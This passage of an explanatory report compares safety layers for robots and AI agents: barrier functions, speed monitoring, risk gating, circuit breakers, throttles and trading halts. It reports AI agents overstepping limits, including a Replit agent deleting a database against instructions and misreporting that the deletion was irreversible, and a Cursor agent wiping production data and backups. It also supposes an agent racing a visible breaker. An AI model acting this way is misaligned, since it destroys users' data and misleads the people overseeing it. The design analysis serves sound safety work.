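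If disturbances have no upper bound, a permanent guarantee of safety may be impossible. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example of a machine on a line that has to stay between −1 and 1. At each step the controller chooses a position, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the machine away from it. Even if the controller always chooses the centre, which is its best option, the machine has about a 32% chance of leaving the safe range at each step and about a 98% chance of leaving it at least once in ten steps.

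The guarantee therefore becomes a limit on the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps. Suppose the controller ensures that the expected value of h after each step is at least a share α of its current value. (Here α is a number between 0 and 1.) For the robot above, updating ten times a second, α is 0.95. An older result then gives

chance of leaving within K steps ≤ 1 − α^K × h₀/B,

where h₀ is the starting value of h and B is the largest value it can ever take. If the robot starts 2 metres outside its minimum distance and the room allows at most 4, the limit for one second is 70%. It is this high even if the noise is tiny, because the formula ignores the size of the noise.

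Cosner and colleagues derive a limit on the probability of crossing the minimum distance that takes the noise into account. If the noise has a standard deviation of at most 5 centimetres per step and no step leaves the robot more than 20 centimetres closer than expected, the limit for one second falls below 0.01%. But for ten seconds, both formulas give nearly 100%. By then the rule would have let the robot come within about a centimetre of its minimum distance, where even a small push would take it across. The robot can cross that line without colliding, but a designer who wants a useful guarantee for a long task needs to make the robot approach more slowly or widen the margin.

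Claims of certain safety deserve particular suspicion. A 2021 paper claimed to prove that one type of barrier function keeps a randomly disturbed system safe with probability one. In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, So, Clark and Fan (2023) used a toy example to show that the theorem was false. They recovered the guarantee with a modified condition, and discuss how it depends on controls of unlimited strength, which no real motor can provide. Under random disturbances, then, a barrier filter can offer much the same assurance as a probabilistic shield, which is a limit on the chance of harm over a stated period, provided that the model of the disturbances is right.

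### Robots that slow down near people

Factories use a standard form of shaping called speed and separation monitoring. A sensor tracks the distance between a robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows as that distance shrinks so that it can always stop before contact. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the alternative, a constant speed low enough for the worst case, makes the robot take longer over every job.

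The International Organization for Standardization set out rules for this method in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard, incorporates part of that specification. The standard covers industrial robots and excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public.

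The smallest permitted distance, called the protective separation distance, is a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) includes a calculation for a small robot arm moving at 0.3 m/s towards a person who approaches at 0.8 m/s. The robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop.

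| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.184 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.024 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.023 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.08 m |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.02 m |
| Z_r | Error in the position of the robot | 0.02 m |
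| S_p | Total | about 0.35 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. If the person approached at 1.6 m/s, the distance would grow to about 0.53 metres with no change to the robot.

In practice, engineers often define two zones around a robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot works at its normal speed while the outer zone is empty, slows linearly with distance as a person approaches through that zone, and stops when the person reaches the inner zone. With a normal speed of 1 m/s and boundaries at 2.5 and 0.5 metres, the speed limits match those in the barrier example, except that they are capped at 1 m/s. Two fields reached the same rule in different ways, and in both versions the robot eventually stops.

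A distance rule that is too cautious can trigger that final stop too often. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional monitor with two controllers that use barrier functions. The conventional monitor assumes that the person approaches at a constant speed. With the paper's settings, including an approach speed of 1.6 m/s, it would let the robot move at 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 metres away and 0.56 m/s at 1 metre, and would make it stop below 0.49 metres. The barrier controllers use the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the two will come while the robot brakes, and they can also steer the robot off its planned path.

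Each controller repeated the same simulated pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds, using recorded movements of a person.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average speed, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitor | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier filter | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
| Barrier controller that also slows down and stays near its path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

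The third controller completed 19 times as many laps as the conventional monitor. The filter in the second row was even faster, but it swerved so far from its path that it missed over a third of its targets and entered the person's workspace.

This result is weak evidence for shaping over blocking, because the conventional monitor also shapes the robot's speed. It came close to blocking only because it used worst-case assumptions about the person. The gain seems to come from better prediction and the freedom to steer around the person. The comparison also measured productivity without reporting how often each controller broke the distance rule. In a test with the real robot, Parma and colleagues found moments when the arm was inside the minimum distance and still moving towards the person, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. They suggest a larger margin, which would reduce the productivity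 gain. If their controller finds no safe action, it brakes as hard as it can.

### Adjusting the value of a risky action

Barrier functions need a quantity such as distance. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to predict the risk of each action the agent could take next, and uses that prediction to adjust how attractive the action looks. In the paper's insulin experiment, the actions are different doses, so choosing a less risky one can mean giving less insulin.

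The agent has five neural networks, called critics, that each estimate the long-term reward of an action. Let Q⁺ be the highest of the five estimates, Q⁻ the lowest, and ρ the predicted risk, between 0 and 1. The agent values the action at

Q_gate = (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.

It then discards every action whose risk is above a limit R_max and takes the remaining action with the highest Q_gate. If every action is above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, however high that is. The table applies these rules to three invented actions, with R_max set to 0.25, as in the insulin experiment.

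| Action | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | Risk ρ | Q_gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.10 | 9.6 | Chosen |
| B | 11 | 1 | 0.20 | 9.0 | Allowed, but worth less than A |
| C | 15 | 12 | 0.30 | 14.1 | Discarded |

The soft adjustment makes the agent prefer A to B, although B has the higher optimistic estimate. It barely changes the value of C, the riskiest action, because the critics nearly agree about C, and if all five gave an action the same value, the formula would return that value whatever the risk. Since the filter discards any action with a risk above 0.25, the pessimistic estimate never gets more than a quarter of the weight in the value of an action that passes. Stopping a dangerous action that the critics agree is rewarding therefore depends on the hard filter, unless training has already taught them to value it less. Training pushes them that way by subtracting a multiple of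 the predicted risk from each reward. That multiple acts like the penalty weight λ in a constrained decision process, except that the researchers set it by hand.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents with diabetes. The controller trained on each patient for a month and then ran for two weeks, choosing a dose every three minutes. The main measure is the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Blood sugar below that range can quickly become an emergency. PPO, in the table, is a standard learning algorithm without a safety constraint.

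| Patients and controller | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% |
| Adults, risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% |
| Adolescents, PPO | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Adolescents, risk-gated | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |

The adolescents did better on all three measures. The adults spent more time in range but also had low blood sugar for about 14 hours in two weeks instead of 7. The paper's theory section defines safety as keeping glucose above a lower limit, and by that definition the risk-gated controller was less safe for adults than an algorithm with no safety constraint. Each group had ten patients, and results varied widely between patients, so none of these gaps is firmly established.

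The second experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for doing its task and incurs cost for unsafe behaviour. In a navigation task called SafetyPointGoal1, risk gating cut the average cost by about two thirds, from PPO's 109.87 to 36.93, but it also cut the reward by about half, from 11.37 to 5.39. Cost per unit of reward fell by 29% in this task and by only 11% in a second task, SafetyPointCircle1, so much of the improvement in safety came from the robot getting less done.

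Two rival methods had lower costs on SafetyPointGoal1, at 25.67 and 5.67, but their rewards were slightly negative, so they were safe mainly because they accomplished little. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had a cost of 90.27, little better than plain PPO. The comparison with rival methods needs some caution because two of them, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, have identical averages and spreads on both tasks. This suggests that they amounted to the same method or that one set of figures is a mistake.

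None of this isolates the effect of shaping. Liu and colleagues varied how much history the agent uses, the number of critics, the limit R_max and the size of the training penalty, but neither the main text nor the appendix compares the soft adjustment alone with the hard filter alone. According to the appendix, the insulin experiment also had separate hard rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. The glucose results therefore reflect at least two kinds of blocking as well as the soft adjustment. The closest evidence about a single part concerns the filter, since raising R_max could substantially increase the time adults or adolescents spent below 70 mg/dL.

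The check on the risk predictor is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated the "realized" risk with the controller's own formula, replacing the predicted next glucose response with the actual one. The predicted and realized risks have a correlation of 0.998 and agree 98% of the time about whether a risk is above the limit. This shows that the model can predict the next response well, but it doesn't test whether the formula measures danger. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't an independent clinical check.

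The predicted risk was above the limit in 47.6% of steps over the period checked. If that figure refers to the doses the controller gave, then almost half the time no available dose passed the filter and the controller used its least-risk fallback, which the soft adjustment doesn't affect.

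## The case for limits that end in a stop: circuit breakers

Advocates of circuit breakers start from the fact that a safety layer knows little about a run when it begins and learns more as the run goes on. They would let the agent act within modest limits at first, and cut it off if signs of trouble build up. A layer that only shapes might go on restarting servers ten at a time even though a few failed to come back after every batch. A layer that only blocks might approve each of those restarts, because it judges them one at a time. (Researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated method that alters a language model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.)

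How much a breaker helps depends on whether harms come in clusters. In the example of the operations agent, which causes an average of 0.2 harms per task of 200 commands, a breaker might end the task after three harmful commands. If all the harm comes from one task in a thousand in which every command does damage, the breaker cuts the harms in that task from 200 to 3, and the average from 0.2 to 0.003 per task. If each command instead carries an independent 0.1% risk, only about one task in 900 ever reaches three harms, so the average barely changes. A breaker therefore protects against a persistent fault, such as an agent mistaking the production servers for test servers, but does little about isolated harms.

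The calculation assumes that the breaker notices each harm before the next command runs. It also shows that the first few harms happen while the breaker waits for evidence. That may be acceptable for three failed restarts but not for three leaked passwords, so a breaker can't replace a block on irreversible actions.

### The software breaker

Programmers used circuit breakers long before anyone built language-model agents. The pattern comes from Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, according to the software library Infuse. Circuit breakers address a common problem in large systems. When a remote service stops working, requests to it wait for replies that don't come and tie up resources that the rest of the system needs.

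arc42's *circuit breaker*, an entry in a guide to software quality, describes three states. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that things flow.

- While the breaker is closed, requests go through and the breaker keeps track of failures.
- Once the failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens and refuses every request immediately, without contacting the service.
- After a cooling-off time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of test requests through. It closes if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

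The breaker in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only failures within a set period, so five failures can open it if they happen within a minute but not if they are spread over a year. The cooling-off time gives the service a chance to recover. Infuse opens after five failures by default and waits 60 seconds. The sample code in *Circuit Breaker*, a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also uses five failures but waits only a tenth of a second.

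A circuit breaker for an agent needs a different rule for when to resume than a software breaker does. An overloaded service may recover within a minute because the requests have stopped. An agent that has mistaken one set of servers for another will probably still be mistaken a minute later, so something besides the passage of time has to change before it continues. Both kinds of breaker also depend on failures that show up quickly, such as an error or a missing reply in software. A failed restart would alert an agent's breaker just as fast, but a leaked password usually gives no such early sign.

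### A breaker for the operations agent

Suppose the operations agent has to restart 400 servers, ten per command. The breaker records a warning whenever a command leaves at least one server unhealthy. It follows four rules:

1. While closed, run each command and check the servers. Open if three commands within ten minutes cause warnings.
2. While open, refuse any command that changes a server, but let the agent read logs. Become half-open once 15 minutes have passed and every failed server is healthy again.
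3. While half-open, let the agent restart one server at a time. Close after three successful restarts in a row, and open again after any failure.
4. If the breaker opens three times in one task, end the task and hand over to a person.

The table traces one invented run in which some of the servers have received a faulty update. Each command takes two minutes.

| Time | Event | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
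| 9:00–9:24 | The first 12 commands restart 120 servers without trouble | Closed |
| 9:26 | Two servers in the next batch fail | Closed, one warning |
| 9:28 | The next batch restarts without trouble | Closed, one warning |
| 9:30 | Three servers fail | Closed, two warnings |
| 9:32 | Four servers fail | Opens |
| 9:47 | The 15 minutes are over, but nine servers are still down | Open |
| 9:55 | An engineer has repaired the nine servers | Half-open |
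| 9:57 | The agent restarts one server, which fails | Opens again |
| 10:20 | The engineer has repaired that server and removed the update from the rest | Half-open |
| 10:26 | Three single restarts have succeeded | Closes |

Ten servers fail in this run. If the agent had continued and servers had kept failing at the rate of the last four batches (9 out of 40), about 63 of the last 280 would have failed. The trial restart at 9:57 was also useful because it showed, with the loss of only one server, that the engineer had repaired the damage without removing its cause. Stopping made the task take nearly an hour longer.

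The example suits a breaker because the service can run for an hour with only some servers restarted. A half-finished database migration can't wait that long, so its breaker would need a fallback action in the open state, such as undoing the last step. Claude Code's handover to the user after repeated refusals is a simpler breaker, with a count and an open state but no trial.

### Separate limits for tripping and restoring

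Some circuit breakers trip on a risk score instead of a failure count. If such a breaker stops the agent when the score rises above a limit and lets it act again as soon as the score falls below the same limit, it will switch on and off repeatedly when the score hovers around that limit. Control engineers solve this with hysteresis, which means setting the limit for stopping higher than the limit for restarting.

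*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a simulation of self-driving cars. Each car has a "gatekeeper" that switches it between an aggressive and a defensive driving style. The nominal risk limit is 2. The gatekeeper switches to defensive driving when the risk rises above 2.2 (1.1 times the limit) and back when it falls below 1.8 (0.9 times the limit). The table applies both approaches to an invented series of scores.

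| Risk score | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit at 2 | Normal | Defensive | Normal | Defensive | Defensive | Normal | Defensive | Normal |
| Trip at 2.2, restore at 1.8 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Normal |

The pair of limits causes two switches instead of the single limit's six, but it lets the car drive normally at a score of 2.1, above the nominal limit. Safety depends on the upper value, so a designer should set it first, then set the lower one far enough below it that ordinary noise in the score doesn't cross the gap.

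In the study, up to 12 of the 24 cars on the road had gatekeepers. Every five steps, a gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures ten steps ahead, calculated the expected risk and averaged it with neighbouring cars' figures. Walters and colleagues ran each configuration 1,200 times. With all 12 gatekeepers active, the cars crashed about as rarely as permanently defensive ones during the first half of a run, though the crash rates diverged in the second half. They also drove nearly as close to their target speed as aggressive cars. Typically only 10–40% of the cars with gatekeepers were in defensive mode at once. With four gatekeepers, the cars crashed only slightly less often than aggressive cars without gatekeepers.

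These results support switching based on predicted risk, but they don't show how much the two limits contributed, because the researchers never ran the gatekeepers with only one limit. They also spread each switch over ten steps, which would by itself reduce erratic driving. And the gatekeepers had complete information about nearby traffic, which a real car lacks.

Another way to prevent flickering is to require a minimum time between changes. *Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a "governor" that checks the decisions of an automated planner defending a small 5G network. The planner can propose measures ranging from monitoring traffic to isolating a device. The governor rejects any change to the same part of the network within 500 milliseconds of the last one, so an attacker who alternates between harmless and suspicious behaviour can't make the defences there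 switch more than twice a second.

Ahmad and colleagues sent the governor 300 alternating requests at twice the permitted rate, and it refused 149, about half, as expected at double the limit. The test confirms that the rule works as designed, but doesn't show that 500 milliseconds is a good choice. They acknowledge that a longer interval makes such attacks harder but slows the response to real changes, and they leave a study of the setting to future work. Their rule, as defined, also delays urgent measures. A circuit breaker can avoid this by applying the minimum time only to restoring action, not to stopping it.

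The governor also ties the force of a measure to the strength of the evidence. It rates monitoring at 0, limiting traffic at 2 and isolating a device at 4, and allows a measure only if its rating is no higher than

max(1, 4 × severity × confidence),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At a severity of 0.75 and full confidence the limit is 3, so the planner may limit traffic but not isolate a device. If confidence falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 1.5, and the planner may only monitor, ask for approval or undo an earlier change. In a run without any attack, a language-model planner submitted 51 proposals and the governor refused 38 of them. It found 19 invalid, such as one that set a traffic limit of zero, five would have restricted protected traffic, and 14 were out of proportion to the threat.

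### Halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with breakers of this kind. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. Near the end of the trading day, only the 20% limit applies. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the fall stayed below 13%.

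China's version failed within its first week. From January 2016, its exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index and closed for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. The authorities withdrew the rule that evening.

Critics blamed the magnet effect: when investors expect a halt, those who might need to sell have a reason to sell before it, which pushes prices towards the limit. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed after the first halt, prices were already close to the level that would close the market. Skeptics point out that the market was falling for other reasons, and Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the breaker was withdrawn. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can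 observe how prices would have moved that day without a breaker.

The magnet effect requires participants who can see the limit coming and gain by acting first. Software services don't rush to act before a breaker opens, but a language-model agent might if it can see its warning count and has a task to finish. It could bundle its remaining work into one large command. Hiding the count from the agent would reduce this risk, and a size limit on each command would contain it.

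The European Union's rules for trading algorithms resemble a breaker for agents more closely, because they constrain a single firm's software rather than a whole market. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to limit how many messages their systems send to an exchange. After a preset number of repeated executions of a trading strategy, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders.

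These rules combine a throttle, an automatic stop and an emergency stop. They don't provide for a timer or trial orders after the automatic stop. This makes sense if the most likely cause of the stop is a fault in the algorithm, because a programming error won't resolve itself in 15 minutes, as market turmoil can.

### Staged designs for AI agents

OpenAI applies a similar idea to its own agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a trajectory monitor that can pause a run. Pausing preserves the work done so far and, like the EU rule, lets a person decide whether the agent resumes.

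DreamGuard, the guardrail that returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK, builds up evidence over a run in a more formal way. It keeps two averages of its score for risk that builds up over a run. One gives recent steps more weight but never quite forgets older ones, and the other covers only the last few steps. DreamGuard then combines both averages with its score for immediate hazards. Leaving out the weights that Lin and colleagues add, the formula is

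combined score = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − long average) × (1 − recent average).

If the immediate hazard is 0.1 and both averages are 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68, so several mild signs together can trigger a HOLD. Both averages come from the same estimates, which the formula partly counts twice, so the score isn't a true probability.

On a set of runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by 3.6 steps on average, and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. Every detection and false-alarm rate reported for this set is a multiple of 1/27, so the researchers probably used only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, and 3.7% would be a single false alarm. They had also trained the system on runs of the same kind. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with hidden malicious instructions, false alarms rose to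 29.4% of safe runs with the same limits.

The researchers also tested DreamGuard on a live agent that used GPT-5.1, with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases.

| Guardrail | Safety rate in unsafe cases | Success in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% (9 of 48) | 94.23% (49 of 52) |
| TS-Guard, the closest rival | 66.67% (32 of 48) | 90.38% (47 of 52) |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% (35 of 48) | 90.38% (47 of 52) |

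The gain over no guardrail is large, with a loss of two harmless tasks. The lead over TS-Guard is three cases, which could easily be chance. A separate test gives more direct evidence that keeping a running record of signs of trouble helps, though only modestly. When Lin and colleagues removed the two averages, the share of unsafe runs that DreamGuard caught fell from 77.2% to 70.1%, and false alarms rose from 9.8% to 10.9%.

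In DreamGuard's published algorithm, both HOLD and BLOCK end the run, but unlike a circuit breaker, the algorithm has no rule for restarting it. This would be a serious problem, because DreamGuard raises false alarms in almost three out of ten safe runs on AgentDojo.

Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, do say what should happen after a refusal. Their system checks proposals from AI planners that manage mobile networks, such as putting a lightly used cell to sleep to save energy. An energy-saving proposal with a risk score of up to 0.30 can go ahead if it passes the other checks, and the system refuses one that scores 0.80 or more. For scores in between, it gathers more evidence, such as whether neighbouring cells have room for the extra traffic.

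A planner may resubmit a refused proposal up to three times, but only if something relevant has changed, such as a missing detail being supplied or a change in the network. Two resubmissions in a row without such a change trip a circuit breaker, which hands the matter to a person.

Liu and colleagues simulated 720 proposals of each of three kinds: repairable by the planner, temporarily impossible, and permanently impossible. With the breaker and retry limit, all the proposals of the first two kinds went through safely, and every permanently impossible one came to an end, half of them by reaching a person. Without these limits, a planner that read the reasons for refusal did just as well on the first two kinds and was faster on the repairable ones, but half of the permanently impossible proposals were still being retried after 24 attempts, when the simulation cut them off. The limits therefore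 ended hopeless loops without making more proposals succeed. The planners were scripts, so a language model might respond differently.

Robots can move between stages within a single movement. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) tested a guardrail that passes low-risk actions, slightly corrects moderately risky ones and lets a recovery controller take over when a collision looks likely. In simulation, a robot arm's collisions fell from 70% of trials to zero, and it still completed every task. In a large maze, however, collisions fell only from 65% of trials to 41%. Chen and Nan report that correction and takeover deal with different stages of risk and work best together. Their guardrail is staged, but it reacts to the risk of the current action, unlike a breaker that accumulates evidence. The "safety contracts" in *Pre-Execution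 Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* also include abort conditions that halt the robot immediately.

### More states, more settings

One objection is that each extra state adds settings, and designers can get any of them wrong. A simple block needs one limit, while the breaker for the operations agent needs a definition of a warning and seven numbers: the batch size, the number of warnings, the period for counting them, the cooling-off time, the size of a trial, the number of successful trials, and the number of openings before a person takes over.

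Settings that look sensible separately can leave a gap. The operations agent's breaker opens after three warnings in ten minutes, so a fault that causes one warning every six minutes never opens it, even though it would cause 240 warnings in a day. A second counter that covers the whole day would close this gap but would add two more settings.

The wireless study gives some support to the objection. Liu and colleagues compared their staged system with simpler ones, including a shield that refuses an action when the network load is too high and has one adjustable margin. In the energy-saving task, both took unsafe actions in about 1% of decision rounds. The shield scored 3.86 on the study's measure of energy saved and the staged system scored 3.15, although it used more data and passed 5% of the rounds to a person. In a second task, protecting the service quality promised to customers, the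 shield was also slightly ahead, at 85.59% against 85.34%, but it hardly acted and passed 15% of the rounds to a person. These tests left out some of the staged system's main features, including its check that the network hasn't changed since an approval. Still, they show that adding stages doesn't automatically improve results.

However, getting the settings somewhat wrong may do limited damage. The same researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each task, with approval limits ranging from half to one and a half times their normal values. The upper estimate for unsafe approvals never exceeded 1.5%, well below their cap of 5%. Usefulness varied more, with the system safely approving from about 20% to 33% of proposals in the service-quality task. The simulated network was calm in these tests, with few conflicts and no outdated information, so they provide little evidence of how bad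 settings would perform in a crisis.

The same limit can also produce a different alarm rate when the agent's work changes. In DreamGuard's live test, the researchers set the HOLD limit with the aim of raising alarms in 60% of safe runs, yet the agent completed 90% of the harmless tasks. A limit based on one kind of task evidently didn't produce the same alarm rate on another. Designers who use such a score would need to check the limit against recordings of the agent's own work, and repeat the check when that work changes.

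If seven settings are too many, the ones for automatic restoration are the easiest to remove. Under the EU's rule for trading algorithms, a firm doesn't need to set a cooling-off time, trial size or number of trials, because a member of staff decides when to start again. The agent then has to wait until someone is available, which may be a minor drawback if the breaker seldom opens.

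## Does slowing an agent prevent harm or postpone it?

A throttle changes how often the operations agent acts, but not how many commands its task needs. Halving the rate from 100 commands an hour to 50 cuts the chance of at least one harm in a given hour from 9.5% to 4.9%. The task then takes four hours instead of two, but the agent still runs 200 commands, so the chance of at least one harm during the task stays at 18%.

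| Commands per hour | Chance of harm in an hour | Time for the task | Chance of harm in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2 hours | 18% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4 hours | 18% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 20 hours | 18% |

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* also suggests that slowing an agent only postpones harm, and its analysis doesn't assume that the commands are independent. If each of n steps carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, however long the steps take. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule from earlier in the conversation in 1.0% of cases when the history was short and in 12.4% when it was long. A throttled agent builds up the same amount of history, but takes longer to do so.

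A throttle reduces harm over a fixed period. If it slows the agent from 100 commands an hour to 50, the agent runs 2,000 commands in a forty-hour week instead of 4,000, and the expected number of harmful commands falls from four to two. The agent also finishes ten tasks instead of twenty. If its owners cancel the remaining ten, the throttle has prevented two harmful commands on average, but if the agent does those tasks the following week, the throttle has only postponed the harm. Comparing safety layers by harm per hour therefore makes throttles look better than comparing them by harm per finished task.

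Slowing an agent can still make a task safer when someone has time to step in, when a slower action does less damage, or when waiting reveals whether the action is safe.

### Time to step in

Suppose the operations agent has mistaken the production servers for test servers, so every command does damage, and a person needs six minutes to notice and stop it. In that time the agent runs ten more commands if it is limited to 100 an hour, but only one if it is limited to 10. The number of further harmful commands is the rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the agent.

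Throttling an agent works because people take a certain number of minutes to react, however fast the agent is. It wouldn't help an automatic check that runs after every tenth command, since the same number of commands would get through at any speed. Like a circuit breaker, throttling also does little about isolated harms.

Extra time is useful only if the person can stop the agent. Willison (2026) reproduces a post by Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, who had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting emails from her inbox in bulk, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed all its processes on that machine. A throttle would probably have saved some of the emails while she ran, but a stop button that worked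 from her phone would have saved more.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost far more in a similar way. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers that sent orders to the stock market. On 1 August 2012, incoming orders activated old code on that server. The code no longer tracked how much of each order it had filled, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. At an average of about 1,500 trades a second, it lost about $10 million a minute but only about $115 a trade.

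Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and the staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers send excess orders too. Earlier that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

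If losses grew in proportion to the number of trades, running at a tenth of the speed would have cut the loss to about $46 million, assuming that staff still took 45 minutes to stop the trading. A halt after one minute would have cut it to about $10 million. Knight's account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew evenly, they passed the limit in about a second.

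A throttle would also have had to allow legitimate trading, since this system usually handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC points to a more specific missing control, a check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. This could have caught the fault without slowing normal trading.

### Harm done by a single command

Some losses happen too fast for a throttle to matter. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone, and he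 believed it. Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

A similar case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. The agent used a powerful access key to delete the company's production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups and led to a 30-hour outage. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production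 Data*, founder Jer Crane recounts alerting Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds.

A limit of one command an hour wouldn't have prevented this, because one command was enough, but a delay on that command could have. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that people requested through its website, but carried out the same request from a program immediately. After recovering PocketOS's data, Railway extended the 48-hour wait to all deletions. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the system schedules each deletion for the end of the wait. The customer can cancel it before then.

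Crane noticed within ten minutes, which would have been soon enough with a 48-hour wait. But he noticed that quickly because the database was in use. If an agent deletes an old backup that nobody looks at for months, the 48 hours may pass without anyone noticing. And if the data stays in use until the wait ends, the first sign of trouble may come too late. Taking the data out of service immediately, while keeping a restorable copy, makes a mistake visible in time.

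Harm can also keep growing after the agent has finished. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in public bug reports about programming tools, including 170 that involved data loss. In one report, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The setup should have cost about $30. The bill would have grown just as fast if the agent had worked at a tenth of the speed, whereas a spending limit would have addressed the problem directly.

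### When a slower action does less damage

A slower robot needs less room to stop. If it takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, a robot moving at speed v stops after

vt + v²/(2a).

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking of 2 m/s², and a person who steps into the robot's path 0.5 metres ahead and stands still.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Stopping distance | Result |
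|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0.75 m | Hits the person at 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.16 m | 0.56 m | Hits the person at about 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.06 m | 0.31 m | Stops 0.19 m away |

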